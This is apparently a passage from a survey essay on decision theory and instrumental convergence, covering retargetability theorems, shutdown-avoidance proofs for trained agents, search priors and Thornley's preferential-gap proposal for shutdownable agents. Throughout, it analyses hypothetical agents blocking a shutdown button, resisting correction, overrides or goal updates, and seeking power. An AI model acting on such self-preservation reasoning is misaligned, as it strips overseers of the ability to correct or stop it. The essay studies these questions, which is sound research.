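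This robot still refuses to charge if only charging could wreck it. But suppose driving straight on also carries a 2% risk of a wreck, which replaces part of its 30% chance of non-delivery. Both options now have the same worst outcome, and the robot charges if d is below about 0.79. Since nearly everything a robot does carries some risk of destroying it, robots may refuse an option for adding a new possibility of disaster less often than the example suggests.

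Sometimes the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman mention Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 finding that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives axioms for an agent that responds to such uncertainty by considering a set of probability distributions. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

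Their axioms include completeness, transitivity and continuity but weaken independence. Mixing two options with the same third option must preserve the agent's preference between them only if the third option offers the same prospects whatever the unknown facts are. The agent must also find a coin toss between two equally good options at least as good as either option. For example, tossing a coin to choose between betting on red and betting on green gives an even chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours in the unknown urn.

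If a goal can only succeed or fail, an agent that follows this rule chooses the plan with the highest guaranteed chance of success. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of delivering if it reaches the charger and a 70% chance if it drives straight on, but roadworks make it unsure of its chance of reaching the charger. If that chance is between 80% and 95%, charging first works at least 72% of the time, so the robot charges. If the chance could be as low as 70%, charging first might work only 63% of the time, so the robot drives straight on. It does so even if the lower figure seems unlikely, because under this rule it can account for that only by leaving the figure out of the set.

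The robot will always take a step that helps under every distribution it considers. If driving straight on is less likely to succeed than charging even under the distribution that is worst for charging, then the lowest chance of success for driving straight on must also be lower. Uncertainty about the probabilities can therefore stop the robot from taking a helpful step only if it thinks the step might not help.

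Uncertainty about a possible disaster has a larger effect. Suppose the risk of a wreck on the way to the charger could be anything from 1% to 10%. The robot acts as if it were 10%, so it charges only if 0.81 − 0.1d is greater than 0.70, which means d must be below 1.1. With a known risk of 5%, the limit was 3.10. If the set contained every possible distribution, the rule would be the same as maximin, and the robot would again have no reason to prefer a likely success to an unlikely one. How strongly such an agent pursues useful means therefore depends on which probabilities it rules out.

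## Agents that satisfice, sample or choose with noise

Nearly all the agents discussed so far pick the option they value most, even if they value lotteries in unusual ways. Many real decision procedures don't do this. A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. A *best-of-k* chooser draws k options at random and takes the best. A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser, picks at random from its top options, such as the top 10%. A *Boltzmann* chooser might pick any option but picks better ones more often, and a number called the *temperature* sets how noisy its choices are.

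Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and expected future work to extend them to learned ones. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli took a step toward this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which replaces optimality with a much weaker condition.

### Retargetable decision rules

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a nearby ghost catches the player, or the player escapes and reaches either a cherry or an apple. The player's utility function gives these endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and the six resulting utility functions form the *orbit* of the player's utility function.

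A maximiser goes to the ghost and dies if the ghost has the utility of 10. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the maximiser survive. Each utility function that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival, and these variants are all different. So four of the six permutations lead to survival.

A decision rule is *retargetable* from death to survival if there is a swap that turns every parameter setting that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely than death. If there are n such swaps, and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many permutations of the parameter favour survival as favour death. The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, it is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. A rule that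 always sends the agent to the ghost, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable.

The paper's Proposition A.11 shows that maximisers, minimisers, Boltzmann choosers, best-of-k choosers, satisficers and quantilisers all have the tendency. The table below gives each rule's chance of surviving in the Pac-Man example. Each column covers two of the six permutations, because swapping the cherry with the apple doesn't affect survival. The rows for the maximiser, minimiser, Boltzmann chooser and satisficer come from the paper, and the others follow from its definitions.

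| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Minimiser | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Best of two random draws | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Quantiliser, top half | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Satisficer, accepts 3 or more | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Random ending | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

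The satisficer accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 and picks between them at random. If the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. Otherwise it accepts the ghost and one fruit, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in only two of the six permutations, and the other four are ties. According to the paper's caption, two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under every rule it lists, but this is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem is still correct, because it only compares the number of permutations that favour survival with the number that favour death, and no permutation makes the satisficer favour death.

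The satisficer's *average* chance of survival is two-thirds, as it is for every other rule in the table. If a rule's choices don't depend on the names of the endings, then over all six permutations it must choose the ghost, the cherry and the apple equally often. The agent survives in two of these three endings, so the average is two-thirds, however well or badly the rule chooses.

### A symmetry argument without expected utility

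The paper's Theorem A.13 covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, however the rule responds to them. It does not cover Buchak's risk-weighted agents, whose choices depend on more than expected utility.

We can include them by using a weaker condition. Call a rule *label-indifferent* if giving the outcomes new names, in both the utility function and the options, makes no difference to its choices. In the Pac-Man example, the argument then has four steps:

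1. Suppose that with some utility function, death is more likely than survival.
2. Swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry. A label-indifferent rule now chooses the cherry as often as it used to choose the ghost, and the ghost as often as it used to choose the cherry.
3. Reaching the cherry is one way of surviving. So survival is now at least as likely as death used to be, and death is now no more likely than survival used to be.
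4. Death used to be more likely than survival, so survival is now more likely than death. Repeating the swap restores the original utility function, so no two functions that favour death share a partner. At least as many permutations favour survival as favour death.

None of these steps uses expected utility, or even assumes that the agent prefers better outcomes. The appendix of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* contains a more general lemma that has essentially the same conditions and also gives the stronger result for several copies.

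A risk-weighted agent is label-indifferent because it calculates the value of a lottery from the utilities and probabilities of the outcomes, not from their names. An agent that follows maximin is also label-indifferent. For choices between lotteries, the larger set of options must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and the relabelling must leave the agent's full set of options unchanged.

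The condition excludes some rules. An agent that habitually goes to the ghost is not label-indifferent, because it keeps this habit when the utilities are reassigned among the options. Quantilisers can also fail the condition, so Proposition A.11 assumes that the quantiliser starts with a uniform distribution over its options. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds whenever the starting distribution makes each surviving option at least as likely as each fatal one.

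It doesn't hold for every starting distribution. Suppose a quantiliser starts with a 90% chance of the ghost and a 5% chance of each fruit, and picks from the top half of this distribution. If the ghost is the worst ending, the two fruits fill only 10 of the top 50 percentage points and the ghost fills the other 40, so the quantiliser dies 80% of the time. It dies more often if it ranks the ghost above either fruit.

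### What the counting proves

The argument covers so many agents that we can learn little from it about any one of them. A minimiser survives in as many permutations as a maximiser, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, and the negatives are also possible goals. The random chooser is a more awkward case because it survives two-thirds of the time without trying to achieve anything, so its survival can't be a means to a goal.

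In the Pac-Man example, more noise can strengthen the tendency. At temperature 1, a Boltzmann chooser probably dies if the ghost is worth 10. Above a temperature of about 10.4, it is more likely to survive than to die, whichever of the six permutations it has, because it hardly responds to the utilities and two of the three endings involve surviving.

The theorem shows that survival leads to more of the listed endings, and that agents whose rules don't favour any ending by name will therefore choose survival for more settings of those rules' parameters. It doesn't show that these agents recognise survival as useful. The result also depends on how we list the endings, and as Thorstad objects, an agent acts on the values it has, not on their permutations.

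Turner (2022) goes further in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and suggests that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. The theorems support this only if the agent's goal is fairly typical of the permutations and the agent is capable enough to resist, and being label-indifferent doesn't guarantee either condition.

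We can separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of pursuing a goal by changing the goal and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the Pac-Man example, a maximiser always dies if the ghost is worth 10 and never dies otherwise, while the random chooser behaves the same way whatever the goal. Averaged over goals, the two survive equally often, but only the maximiser's survival depends on what it would gain by surviving.

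### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

A random chooser in the table picks an *ending* at random and then brings it about, which takes a lot of skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

Whether an agent that chooses at random tends to keep its options open can depend on whether it picks among outcomes or among actions. Suppose a robot is in a building with one exit, which it can reach only by taking the correct branch at each of ten two-way junctions. It could end the day at one place inside or at any of 99 places outside. If the robot picks one of the 100 places at random, and can get to any of them, it leaves the building 99% of the time. If it instead picks a random branch at each junction, with no second attempt, it leaves with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

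The two kinds of choice can also lead to opposite tendencies. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps and starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli ask us to imagine that every action except down is fatal. If the agent assigns rewards to its immediate actions and picks the one with the highest reward, at least four-fifths of the permutations (ignoring ties) favour a fatal action, so the agent tends to die. If it instead assigns rewards to later results and plans ahead, most permutations favour going down, because only a living agent can reach most of those results.

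Learning algorithms add another difficulty, since they have to discover an outcome before its reward can affect them. Leaving the first room of the real game requires a key. Turner and Tadepalli consider DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015. The standard version scored zero in this game in published results, so they infer that it never got the first key. Suppose we reward an agent at the end of the game for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds, and choose how much each item is worth. DQN would receive zero whatever values we chose, so swapping them could not make it leave the room.

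Now suppose that an algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, where it can find a sword, and that every item has a different positive value. If it stays in the first room, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping those two values sends it out to get the sword. An agent that can reach any item and always picks the best final result leaves the room for at least three-quarters of the permutations of the four values, because every item except the key (the sword, torch and amulet) is outside.

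Simple problems require less skill. Suppose an agent chooses among five levers with fixed rewards. On each trial, it has a 90% chance of pulling the lever with the highest estimated reward and a 10% chance of pulling one of the other four at random. The chance that it never tries the best lever in 100 trials is at most 0.975^100, or about 8%.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. In 2022, they thought that trained agents didn't resist their designers because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions this would take. If that was the reason, the same goals could lead to different behaviour as agents become more capable. The counting argument can therefore fail when an agent can't find or reach the outcomes being counted, even though it still holds when the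 agent only compares them noisily.

### Goals that fit the training data

Training also makes some goals much more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. The agent learns one of these functions, which may not be the one its designers used.

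One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent could learn either to reach the coin or to reach the end, since both goals fit the data. When the coin was moved in earlier experiments, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent enters a completely new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or do something else. The rewards of the new states don't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so we can permute them freely and stay within the training-compatible set. The proof then has three steps:

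1. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once.
2. Choose another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, its discounted number of visits to this state is more than 1. The shutdown reward must therefore be higher than the reward for this state, or shutdown wouldn't be optimal.
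3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly if it stays on, and would get only the lower one by shutting down. It therefore avoids shutdown.

If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations that favour one choice or the other make the agent avoid shutdown. For example, if the delivery robot moves to an unfamiliar warehouse with nine places where it could stay, the bound is 90%. If the robot takes ten steps to reach one of these places and can remain there, the condition on later rewards is γ^9/(1 − γ) > 1, which holds for discount rates above about 0.82.

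This result partly answers the objection that the earlier theorems cover goals no training process would produce. But it still depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn at random from the training-compatible set. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and rewards can't be negative. If they could, the agent might lose more on the way to the better state than it gains there. The result relaxes an assumption about which goal the agent has, but it still assumes the agent follows an optimal policy for that goal.

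The hardest assumption to accept is that rewards for new states are drawn at random. The training data are consistent with any rewards for those states, but a learning algorithm usually extends patterns it has already found. The CoinRun agent, for example, behaved as if the end of an unfamiliar level were as good as the end of a familiar one. Similarly, a delivery robot that had learned to stop whenever someone pressed a red button might also stop when someone pressed the same kind of button in a new warehouse.

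Tarsney points out that results which rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to claims of instrumental convergence. That applies to this theorem, but the theorem does show that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out avoiding shutdown later. Any reason to expect the system to allow shutdown therefore has to come from how it generalises.

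### Search priors

An agent can also miss a useful step because it rarely considers that step. A path's *search prior* is the probability that a system considers or produces that path before taking its value into account. A robot that has almost always driven straight to its customers may have a low search prior for going to the charger, even if it would recognise the advantage of doing so once it compared the two options.

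A simple way to combine the prior with value is to make the probability of choosing a path x proportional to

prior(x) × exp(value(x)/β),

where β is the temperature. When β is close to zero, the agent nearly always chooses the best path that has any prior probability at all. When β is very large, it just follows its prior. If the prior is uniform, the rule is the same as ordinary Boltzmann choice.

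If the values are the delivery robot's chances of success (85.5% if it charges first and 70% if it drives straight on), it charges first with the following probabilities.

| Temperature β | No preference in the prior | 1% prior on charging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 95.9% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the robot responds quite strongly to value, but with a 1% prior on charging it still charges less than one time in twenty. Charging becomes as likely as driving straight on only when the temperature falls to about 0.034. In general, for a path to be at least as likely as the alternative, its value advantage must be at least the temperature β times the logarithm of the prior odds against it. For a 1% prior this is about 4.6β, so at a temperature of 0.1 charging would need an advantage of 0.46. Its advantage can't exceed 0.3, because driving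 straight on already works 70% of the time. Even if charging made delivery certain, the robot would charge only about 17% of the time.

Ortega and Braun derive this rule from a trade-off between value and the cost of processing information. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that has to flee from a predator. If it considered every possible escape route, the predator would probably eat it before it had finished. In their model, the agent starts with its prior probabilities and pays more the further it moves away from them. It chooses the probabilities p(x) that maximise

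Σ p(x) value(x) − β Σ p(x) log[p(x)/prior(x)].

The left-hand sum is expected utility, and the right-hand sum measures how far the agent has moved from its prior. Ortega and Braun use β for the reciprocal of the temperature, so a higher β in their paper means less noise. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes this reciprocal as setting the exchange rate between units of information and units of utility.

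With a 1% prior and a temperature of 0.02, the robot delivers about 84.9% of its parcels, and the information penalty is equivalent to 8.5 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the same move away from the prior would carry a penalty five times as large, about 42 points, for a gain of roughly 15. The robot therefore stays close to its habit because, according to the model, the effort of thinking its way out outweighs the gain, not because it has miscalculated the value of charging.

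Ortega and Braun suppose that the agent samples options until its resources run out. It doesn't reason about its limits, and the formula is an observer's description of the result. The agent therefore doesn't have to optimise its thinking as well as its choice, which would be harder than the problem a strict maximiser solves. Ortega and Braun compare the agent to someone who draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number. Each extra draw helps less on average, so if each draw carries a penalty, it is eventually better to stop. In their example, with values from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

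They also prove that sampling and the formula give increasingly similar results as the number of samples grows. This gives the formula limited support, because with enough samples both almost always choose the best option. The two can differ a lot when the agent draws few samples. Suppose the robot draws k plans from its prior, each with a 1% chance of including the charger, and takes the best one. It charges with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is 9.6% for ten draws, 50% for 69 and 95% for 300. As long as charging is better, how much better it is doesn't affect this probability. With a one-in-a-million prior, the robot would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of charging.

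Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply a similar idea to people, treating human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. An agent that works this way would still tend to find a useful means when the benefit is large compared with the computation needed to find it. It might overlook one that helps only a little or is very hard to find. But Lieder and Griffiths also acknowledge that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given observation. If we see the robot drive past the charger, we can't tell whether it has a low prior, a high temperature or a goal that charging wouldn't help.

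### Priors that change the prediction

Even an agent with "no prior" has a uniform prior over some list of options, and its choices depend on how that list is drawn up. Suppose there are nine equally good roads straight to the customer. At a temperature of 0.1, a Boltzmann robot that treats each road as a separate option charges only 34% of the time, down from 82.5% when going straight is a single option, even though the charger is the same. If we give charging half of the prior and divide the other half between the nine roads, the robot charges 82.5% of the time again. Ortega and Braun note that critics of Boltzmann-style rules object to how they handle added options, and reply that a new set of options may call for a new prior and a new temperature.

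A prior can also produce behaviour that looks like instrumental convergence. Suppose the robot learned by copying drivers who nearly always charge first, which gives charging a 90% prior. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot charges 97.7% of the time. If roadworks reduce its chance of reaching the charger to 70%, charging first works only 63% of the time. The robot still charges 82% of the time, although charging now makes delivery less likely. To find out whether it charges because charging helps, we would have to vary how much charging helps and see how its behaviour changes.

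Noise also affects whether an agent should keep its options open. Suppose one road leads only to the customer, and another leads to a junction from which the robot can reach either the customer or a ditch. The junction gives it every option that the direct road does, so a strict maximiser never prefers the direct road. But a Boltzmann robot with a temperature of 0.5, a uniform prior, and values of 1 for delivery and 0 for the ditch will drive from the junction into the ditch 12% of the time. If it can predict its own mistakes, it has a reason to take the direct road.

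This weakens Tarsney's argument about inclusion, which assumes that an agent will make the best use of its later options. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) applies the trade-off between utility and information costs to whole decision trees. In Ortega and Braun's version, the value of a later choice lies between the average value of its options under the prior and the value of the best one. Adding a bad option can therefore lower the value of a choice for a noisy agent, but makes no difference to a strict maximiser.

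The same noise gives the agent more reason to improve its own thinking, which is another of Bostrom's convergent means. If the robot with a 1% prior on charging could lower its temperature from 0.1 to 0.02, its chance of delivery would rise from 70.7% to 84.9%. A robot that already chose perfectly would gain nothing from this. But upgrading also has a search prior, so a robot that almost never considers changing how it thinks may keep missing the charger.

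## Incomplete, shifting and self-defeating preferences

A noisy agent can miss a useful step even when it knows what it wants. An agent's preferences can also cause problems if they leave some options unranked, change over time, or lead it to make plans it won't carry out. In each case, the agent has less reason to pursue at least one of the usual convergent means.

### Several utility functions at once

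No single utility function can exactly represent an agent with preferential gaps, but a set of functions often can. The agent then finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under *every* function in the set. The agent has a gap between two lotteries when some functions in the set rank them in opposite orders.

In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory and showed that, under suitable conditions, one utility function can still agree with all of an agent's strict preferences, though it also ranks pairs the agent leaves unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly, including which pairs are unranked, if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity.

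Representing incomplete preferences can take several utility functions, for a geometric reason. Suppose an agent welcomes a shift of ten percentage points of probability from non-delivery to delivery. By independence, it welcomes the same shift whatever lottery it starts from, and by transitivity it welcomes any combination of welcome shifts. The welcome shifts therefore form a cone. If the cone includes its edges, it is the overlap of a number of half-spaces, each containing all the shifts that don't lower the expected value of one particular utility function. If preferences are complete, the agent welcomes every shift or its opposite, so the cone is a single half-space and one utility function is enough.

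Suppose the delivery robot cares about deliveries and about how much charge it has left at the end of the day. It hasn't settled on an exchange rate, but it values a unit of charge at between 0.01 and 0.05 deliveries. As before, checking the bridge raises its chance of delivery from 70% to 88%, but the check now uses some charge.

| Charge used by the check | Net gain if a unit is worth 0.01 | Net gain if a unit is worth 0.05 | What the robot's preferences say |
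|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | +0.15 | +0.03 | It must check |
| 6 units | +0.12 | −0.12 | It may do either |
| 20 units | −0.02 | −0.82 | It must not check |

The robot must check when checking uses less than 3.6 units, and must not when it uses more than 18. A strict maximiser with a settled exchange rate in the same range would have one cut-off between those figures. So the gap leaves a range of cases in which we can't predict from the robot's preferences what it will do, but it doesn't make the robot generally less interested in information.

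In that range, its behaviour depends on how it chooses when its preferences don't settle the choice. This matters a lot for means that are permanent. Suppose a second battery is worthwhile according to only some of the robot's utility functions, and the robot tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to have one fitted. After ten mornings, it has the battery with probability 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9%. A robot with the same preferences that changes nothing unless it strictly prefers the change never gets the battery.

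Some of Tarsney's results also hold for agents with gaps in their preferences. His argument about interiority still works if the agent strictly prefers at least one lottery to another, because the larger menu then contains something slightly better than each lottery on the smaller one. Such an agent therefore still prefers power that enlarges its menu in every direction, if it gives up nothing to get it. Under inclusion, where the larger menu merely adds some options, the agent no longer has the same reason to choose the larger menu. If the robot can't rank the two houses, it has no more reason to take the road to the junction than the road that leads only to the first house.

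Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that anyone who predicts self-preservation in an agent with several final goals has to say how the agent balances those goals when they conflict. One possible rule is that the agent is required to take a step only if every goal favors it. This rule is demanding, because a single goal that counts against a step makes the step optional.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

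Elliott Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown. In his 2024 theorem, as Thorstad presents it, an agent knows that someone may press its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The main steps are short:

1. The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. All three actions therefore lead to the same two prospects, one for each state of the button, with different probabilities.
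2. Suppose the agent prefers its prospects if nobody presses the button.
3. A higher chance of a preferred prospect is better. So the agent tries to prevent the press.

If the agent prefers its prospects after the shutdown button is pressed, it tries to cause a press. The theorem also assumes transitivity, backward induction, a weak form of independence, and preferences that don't depend on what else is available. It doesn't assume completeness, so an agent needn't be a strict maximiser to protect itself in this way and only needs a preference about whether it stays on.

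Making the agent exactly indifferent does not work if its preferences are complete. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a short day with two deliveries and a long day with five. If it likes deliveries, it prefers a long day with six to the short day, and it will protect itself whenever it expects six. To be indifferent in both cases, it would also have to be indifferent between five deliveries and six, which would make it useless.

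A preferential gap avoids this, because the agent still has no preference after either option is slightly improved. Thornley's condition, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), lets the agent prefer one history to another only if both have the same length. The robot prefers six deliveries to five on a long day, and two to one on a short day, but has no preference between a long day and a short one.

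POST concerns definite histories, but an agent that interferes with its button usually changes only how likely each history is. Suppose blocking the button makes a long day more likely but takes time, so the robot loses half a delivery.

| Action | Chance of a long day | Deliveries on a short day | Deliveries on a long day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 60% | 2 | 5 |
| Block it | 90% | 1.5 | 4.5 |

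A strict maximiser that wants only deliveries blocks the button, because this gives it an average of 4.2 deliveries instead of 3.8. An agent that compares the actions separately for each day length leaves the button alone, because doing so gives better results on both short and long days.

POST alone doesn't imply this second way of comparing plans. We could represent the robot's gap with many utility functions, each of which counts deliveries and adds a different bonus or penalty for a long day. With no bonus or penalty, blocking is better by 0.4. With a penalty of 3, leaving the button alone is better by 0.5. The functions disagree, so if the robot decides by unanimity, it *may* block the button. A designer who wants the robot never to give anything up to run longer has to add a rule that it compares plans length by length and ignores how likely each length is.

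Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave in roughly this way, building on earlier work by Thornley and others. Thorstad describes their experiments, which took place in gridworlds, small simulated mazes where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The researchers scored its policy on two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the game's length,

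−Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l),

which is highest when the agent makes every possible length equally likely. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it brings about.

Suppose a game lasts either two steps, with at most one coin within reach, or five steps, with at most two.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
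|---|---|---|---|
| Always lengthens the game and collects both coins | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Picks a length by coin toss and collects all it can | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Picks a length by coin toss and collects nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with a reward function called DReST, which gives less reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

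Neutrality in this sense is evidence that the coin-tossing agent has no preference about length, but it is not the same as accepting shutdown, because the agent still lengthens its game half the time. If an extra coin were added to the longer game, an indifferent agent would always choose that game, whereas an agent with a gap would keep choosing at random. The next test is whether such agents refuse to give up coins for a better chance of a longer game, as the robot refuses to give up half a delivery. Refusing would be closer to the behaviour people want from a system with a shutdown button.

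### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can for each possible length of the game but ignores its own influence on the length. If the longer game contained 100 coins instead of two, the agent would still choose that game only half the time and collect an average of 50.5 coins.

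Thorstad concludes that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. He is right that the loss in coins can grow without limit, but with two lengths it never exceeds half of what the best policy would collect. With ten equally likely lengths, it could reach 90% of that amount.

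The same disregard for length could make a robot neglect its own maintenance. Suppose a service takes half as long as a delivery and cuts the risk of a breakdown at noon from 40% to 10%. If a breakdown counts as a short day, the figures are the same as in the table for the shutdown button, and the robot skips the service for the same reason that it leaves the button alone. Designers could instead measure a day's length by when somebody presses the button, whether or not the robot is still working. A breakdown would then make the day worse without making it shorter, so the robot would have a reason to avoid breakdowns but still no reason to protect itself from the button.

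POST also doesn't rule out resistance to other kinds of interference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an agent is a liability for whatever goal it has. An override can redirect the robot to different customers without ending its day earlier. Since POST allows preferences between days of the same length, the robot may still prefer to avoid that override and may spend resources to do so.

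Thorstad also doubts that designers need to go this far. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street than leave it there, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather obey than keep it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that staying on may be harmful. Suppose that staying on lets a robot make three more deliveries, and that it regards a serious accident as being as bad as losing 1,000 deliveries. It then prefers to shut down if the request raises its estimate of the chance of an accident above 3/1,003, or about 0.3%. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it has ignored a request, which conflicts with the assumption that it doesn't mind having interfered with the button.

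This reply works only if the agent counts the accident as a loss and believes that people who ask it to stop know something it doesn't. Thorstad accepts that an agent unconcerned with human preferences would not respond this way, but he thinks that those who expect catastrophe have to argue that agents would be so unconcerned. An agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still stop when they urgently warn it of a disaster. His argument covers such emergencies better than routine shutdowns, where a request may mean only that someone wants to go home.

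*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on what people want. It models shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them. Each act combines an ordinary action with an instruction to shut down or not, and the person communicates the instruction along with their preferences. The model requires preferences about the ordinary action and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. The machine stops because the person wants it to, so it stops only as reliably as it cares about what the person wants. Thornley's approach, by contrast, is meant to work even if training gives the agent the wrong goals, as long as training also produces the right gaps in its preferences.

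### Whether an agent has reason to keep its goals

Bostrom's list of convergent means includes keeping one's present final goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents must do this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for agents with almost any goals, so its supporters can rely only on means-rationality.

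A critic in an online discussion of the paper illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. There seems to be no time when she has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

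The obvious objection is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall stays unpainted, Marian no longer wants it blue, so she never fails at a goal she has.

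The critic answers that means-rationality requires taking the means to one's goals, not avoiding failure. While Marian is deciding, keeping her goal is a necessary means to a blue wall, and she doesn't take it. This seems right if having the goal involves wanting the wall to be blue, since ceasing to care about the wall doesn't get it painted. The exception is more plausible if all she wants is never to fail at a goal she currently has, but that is a different goal, and she could achieve it perfectly by giving up every goal.

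Another possible answer is that the requirement applies to the two days as a whole. *Rational Powers in Action III* describes a theory on which someone pursues the end of baking a cake over an extended period, with pauses for unrelated activities. On such a theory, Marian could fail to take sufficient means over the two days even if she does nothing wrong at any single moment. But the theory would still have to explain why the requirement binds her after she has stopped pursuing the end.

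Southan describes the paper's target as narrow. He accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and denies only that abandoning it is instrumentally irrational. He does not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. To predict whether a system will do so, we need to know how it evaluates a future in which its goals have changed.

Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries today. Tonight, it can accept an update that changes its goal from delivering parcels to photographing bridges. Tomorrow, it will make ten more deliveries if it refuses the update, or take 30 photographs if it accepts.

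| How the robot evaluates the update | Refuses | Accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges both days by its present goal | 20 | 10 | Refuses |
| Judges each day by the goal it has on that day | 20 | 40 | Accepts |
| Considers only today | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Counts failures at goals it still has | 0 failures | 0 failures | No preference |

An agent of the first kind has the familiar reason to protect its goals. A commenter in the discussion cites a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that such agents resist changes to their goals. An agent of the second kind would rewrite itself, if it could, to have goals that are as easy as possible to satisfy. The commenter who raises this possibility thinks AI systems are more likely to be of the first kind, partly because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan finds this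 plausible but points out that it relies on evidence about which systems are likely, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a claim about any superintelligence, however alien.

Even an agent of the first kind has no reason to preserve parts of its goal that it doesn't expect to affect its later choices. One commenter imagines a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to fetch materials before making them. If killing someone wouldn't help it make more paperclips, it loses nothing by forgetting the ban on killing once it has the materials.

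### Gathering resources for a different goal

Goals could also change on a schedule, or through training that the agent can't influence. Tarsney's proofs rely on a fixed utility function. Without one, a resource that the robot gathers today may serve a goal it doesn't have yet.

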